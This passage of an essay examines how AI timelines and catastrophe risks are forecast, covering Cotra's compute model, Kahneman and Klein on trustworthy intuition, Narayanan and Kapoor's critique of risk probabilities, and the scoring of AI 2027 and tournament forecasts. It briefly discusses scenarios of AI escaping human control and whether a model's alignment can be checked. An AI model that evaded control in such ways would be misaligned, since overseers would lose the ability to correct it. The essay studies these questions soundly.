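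She had also written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part. A blogger called nostalgebraist cited that admission as a reason to distrust the result, years before the data came in. The main advantage of a causal model for outsiders is that they can find the weak part and replace it without starting again. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's version, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030. That agrees with what many forecasters thought in early 2026, but it is still an untested forecast.

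Cotra's error was also the opposite of the planning fallacy. Students and builders underestimate how long their work will take, whereas she underestimated how fast the inputs to AI would grow. One model can't show which way causal models usually err, but it does show why a builder's typical overrun is a poor correction for a forecast like hers.

Yudkowsky's objection to the model was closer to an argument from first principles. He distrusted comparisons with the brain, and he also argued that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. So AI would arrive sooner than Cotra said, either because current methods worked quickly or because something replaced them. Alexander concluded that nothing had replaced them by early 2026 and that progress had been mostly smooth and measurable, as Cotra had assumed. But current methods had advanced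 quickly enough for an early date to look likely. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore held up better than the point he had stressed most. He gave no date or rate of progress, so it is hard to judge how much credit he deserves.

An argument like this can also feel stronger than it is. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict students' class standing from their first-year grades, people made nearly the same prediction from a single B as from an A and a C. They were much more confident about the single B, even though one grade is less evidence than two. People seem to trust evidence more when it is consistent. The premises of a first-principles argument are usually consistent because one person chose them to fit together. Feeling confident in the conclusion is therefore weak evidence that it is true.

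The numbers can also depend heavily on uncertain inputs. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimated the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, using conditional probabilities that were each uncertain by orders of magnitude. He warned that a single average can mislead in such cases. Much smaller uncertainties also change the result. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen, and each has a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the total probability is about 3%. It would be 1% if each chance were 40%, and nearly 8% if each were 60%.

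Kahneman and Tversky's point about the building applies here, but it could support either side. Someone who thinks AI will be safe only if developers get a long list of precautions right is in the builder's position and should expect at least one to fail. By the same reasoning, a person who thinks a catastrophe requires many conditions should doubt that it will happen. The planning research doesn't show whether safety or catastrophe is the outcome that depends on many conditions.

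The curriculum team also had a trend, but it didn't continue because the later chapters were harder than the early ones. When a forecaster gives a reason for expecting a trend to continue, other people can check the reason. If she says that growing computation drives AI progress, they can check whether developers are still buying more of it each year and ask what she expects if developers stop. Kahneman and Tversky noticed that experts often give a range that assumes normal conditions, and say it won't apply if there is a war or a depression. Such a range leaves out part of the uncertainty.

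Trends can also break upwards. An AI system's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete, measured in human working time. Alexander describes time horizons starting to grow faster in about 2024. Developers had begun to let models use more computation while answering a question. A forecaster who had extended the older trend, even with good reason, would have underestimated progress.

### Whose opinion it is

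Calling a judgment an independent impression identifies only whose judgment it is. That judgment could rest on a model or a hunch, so independent impressions shouldn't be ranked alongside either. The planning studies therefore can't count as evidence for or against independent impressions as a whole.

The relevant track record is therefore the person's. *2025 in AI predictions* grades what named people said would happen that year. It marks Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human as mostly false. Another forecaster, Aidan McLau, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, but none of them did. A good forecaster's 60% predictions should fail four times in ten, so this failure alone is very little evidence about how well he forecasts.

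Kokotajlo's record is better known. In 2021 he described year by year what AI might look like up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* joked that he "got it all right" before listing some misses. He had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The praise came from a co-author introducing their new forecast, and people had more reason to revisit his predictions than 2021 forecasts that had gone badly. His record is still evidence that he is worth listening to about the next few years of AI, but it doesn't show whether his accuracy came from his models, his trends or his instincts.

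A listener who mistakes an independent impression for a raw estimate can also make a numerical error. In the invented example, the researcher may already have used the class average to move her estimate from 5 years to 19. If she reports 19 years as her inside view and a listener applies the formula again, he will correct for the same fault twice and get 40 + 0.6 × (19 − 40), or 27.4 years.

### When to trust a hunch

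Daniel Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein found that hunches shouldn't always rank last as evidence, even though the person can't say what they rest on. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that confident intuitions were wrong. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on when intuition deserves trust.

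"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise," a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, treats skilled intuition as recognition. Something in the situation reminds an experienced person of earlier cases, and an answer comes to mind without step-by-step reasoning. For such intuition to be reliable, the environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice and quick, clear feedback to learn them.

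One of their examples is nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used them to train new staff. The nurses' hunches were reliable before anyone could explain them, and identifying the signs behind them allowed other people to check them.

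Kahneman had the reverse experience in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training, watched them in field tests, and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, so their ρ was close to zero. He still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate. Kahneman and Klein concluded that people can't tell good intuitions from bad ones by how confident they feel.

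People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. A doctor in the early twentieth century often sensed that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

By these standards, some of an AI researcher's hunches deserve much more trust than others. She may have started hundreds of training runs and learned within days which ones failed, so her feeling that a new run is going wrong could well be like the nurses'. Nobody has had that kind of practice predicting the arrival of human-level AI. Kahneman and Klein thought long-range political forecasts were close to hopeless because events are too irregular. They also warned that professionals skilled at one task often fail to notice when they have moved to a task they are less skilled at. For example, auditors may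 judge a company's accounts well but be much worse at spotting fraud. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers have agreed since the 1990s that expertise appears only under particular conditions.

A simple rule can predict better than a hunch when the available signs are only weakly related to the outcome. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which a mechanical rule predicted better than professionals in 63 studies, worse in 8 and about equally well in the rest. The rules did better largely because they were consistent, whereas people often judge the same case differently on different days. But building such a rule requires a collection of similar cases with known outcomes. There is no such collection for human-level AI, which is why people turned to hunches in the first place.

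### Can any of this support a probability of catastrophe?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that none of these grounds is good enough for the probabilities people quote in debates about AI policy. They ask how a forecaster could justify such a probability to a sceptic.

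A forecaster might use past cases, as a car insurer does. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing which cases to use, the reference class, always takes judgment, and that this matters more for some forecasts than others. An insurer's estimate might change by 20% if it used a different set of drivers. For AI, people have proposed reference classes as different as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. In their view, we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

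Or the forecaster might calculate the risk from a theory, which works for asteroids. Astronomers can use the thousands of small impacts they have recorded to estimate how often large ones should happen, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. The risk from AI depends on future discoveries and on what governments do, and nobody has a comparable theory of those. Models based on the brain's computation rest on much weaker assumptions and don't address loss of control.

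The last thing called an inside view is the forecaster's own judgment. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about the risks from AI. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons people gave and found speculation that anyone might offer, with hardly any quantitative models.

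Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record on other questions can show whose judgment to trust about very rare events. They imagine a forecaster, F, who knows the true probability of every event, and G, who knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%. G therefore exaggerates small risks, perhaps by a factor of thousands. Yet if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, G is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and by less than one percentage point. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that F would get a better Brier score than G.

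This figure is so large partly because F and G answer different questions, which lets luck in the outcomes hide the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. About 1,000 of those events would have a true chance below 1%, and about five of them would happen, while G's forecasts would imply ten. Asking only about rare events would reduce the number of questions further. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling such exaggeration undetectable. But their more basic objection remains, which is that someone could learn to judge the risk of rare floods or bank failures very well without being good at judging the risk from AI.

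They also doubt that averaging many forecasts would help, because the forecasters may share a bias. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that everyone who takes a position on AI policy already has some estimate of the risk, and that a number is clearer than a word such as "negligible". Changes in the number are also informative. For example, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion, while newspapers were still publishing articles saying it wouldn't happen.

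The reply also includes an invented example that unintentionally supports its case. A sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. He gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and says he would raise the risk to one in a thousand after such an attack. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already makes the risk at least one in 100,000, ten times his starting figure. Nobody could have found the inconsistency if he had said only that he wasn't very worried, although estimates can be consistent and still all be wrong.

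The two sides are partly arguing about different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind if researchers or companies use these probabilities. They object to governments restricting what people may do based on figures that nobody can justify to those affected, which is an argument about legitimate government as much as about forecasting. Aryeh Englander, a reader of AI Snake Oil, the blog where their essay appeared, asked how they could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor had put the burden of proof on anyone who wants restrictions. Someone who thinks the burden should fall on the developers of a possibly dangerous technology could accept everything they say about forecasting and reach the opposite conclusion about policy.

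### What AI forecasts have shown so far

Narayanan and Kapoor view forecasts of AI milestones more favorably, because people can score them and forecasters can build a track record. People have now scored some of these forecasts.

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed one could be, knowing that every added detail made the whole less likely. The overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing.

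In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared AI 2027's account of 2025 with what had happened. For each of 15 numerical predictions, they estimated how fast progress had been compared with the scenario. They concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on track.

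| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% depends on several choices. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged within each category before combining the categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. If they had counted every prediction equally, the average would have been 75% and the median 84%. On the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, progress was 1.04 times as fast as their model's central path but 0.66 times as fast as the path on a published graph of theirs that contained an error. For how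 much AI speeds up AI research, they compared one of their own estimates with another. The AI Futures Project told a reader that their original estimate for early 2025 had been too high because they made it before the release of a trial that found AI coding tools slowed experienced programmers down.

The grading is still useful because the writers made numerical predictions and published their misses. They also used the result to revise their forecast. In the scenario, full automation of coding was about 21 months away. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 32 months, until late 2027, and superintelligence would follow by mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both estimates assume that a ratio measured over less than a year will hold for several more years.

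Earlier forecasters had erred in the other direction, by expecting less progress in AI than there was. In the tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discussed, 169 participants made forecasts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions, on subjects that included nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts both made this error about AI, and that the two groups did about equally well overall. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, and the experts 24.6%.

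The experts' better results on the AI questions do not clearly support the inside view. Superforecasters are known for starting with base rates, and the experts knew the subject, but the organisers did not assign anyone a method, and the two groups spent months exchanging arguments. The experts may have done better because they used causal models, because they followed recent trends more closely, or because AI enthusiasts give higher numbers. The AI questions were also not independent tests, since one period of fast progress would make a cautious forecaster wrong on all of them.

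*AI 2027* doesn't compare the two views any better. It combined trends, a model and intuitions, and nobody forecast the same 15 measures from base rates alone. In a separate survey about 2025, other forecasters missed in both directions. They expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of the year, but it was 81%, and they predicted only about half of the AI companies' combined revenue. Flyvbjerg could calculate an uplift for railways because forecasts of their costs were nearly always too low, but forecasts of AI progress have so far not had such a consistent bias.

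A cleaner test would have the same people forecast many unrelated technologies, recording one forecast from a reference class and another from a model before combining the two. Until someone runs that test, the scores only show how particular people did on particular questions.

Even perfect forecasts of benchmark scores would not settle much of the argument about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because some of them think benchmarks measure very little of what matters. A forecast of catastrophe also depends on claims about what goals such an AI would have and whether anyone could stop it.

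Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 50%, and that both correctly predicted every benchmark result for five years. Those results were equally likely on both views, so they aren't evidence for one over the other.

The record would matter more if the disagreement were about capabilities. Someone might estimate a 0.5% chance of an AI catastrophe by giving a 10% chance to human-level AI this century and a 5% chance to a catastrophe if it arrives. If fast progress persuades him to raise the 10% to 80%, his total rises to 4%. The benchmark results have corrected his first number but have not tested the 5%. Similarly, AI 2027's predictions about benchmarks and revenue could be scored against published figures, but a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* thought nobody could grade the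 claim that a model was aligned until something went seriously wrong.
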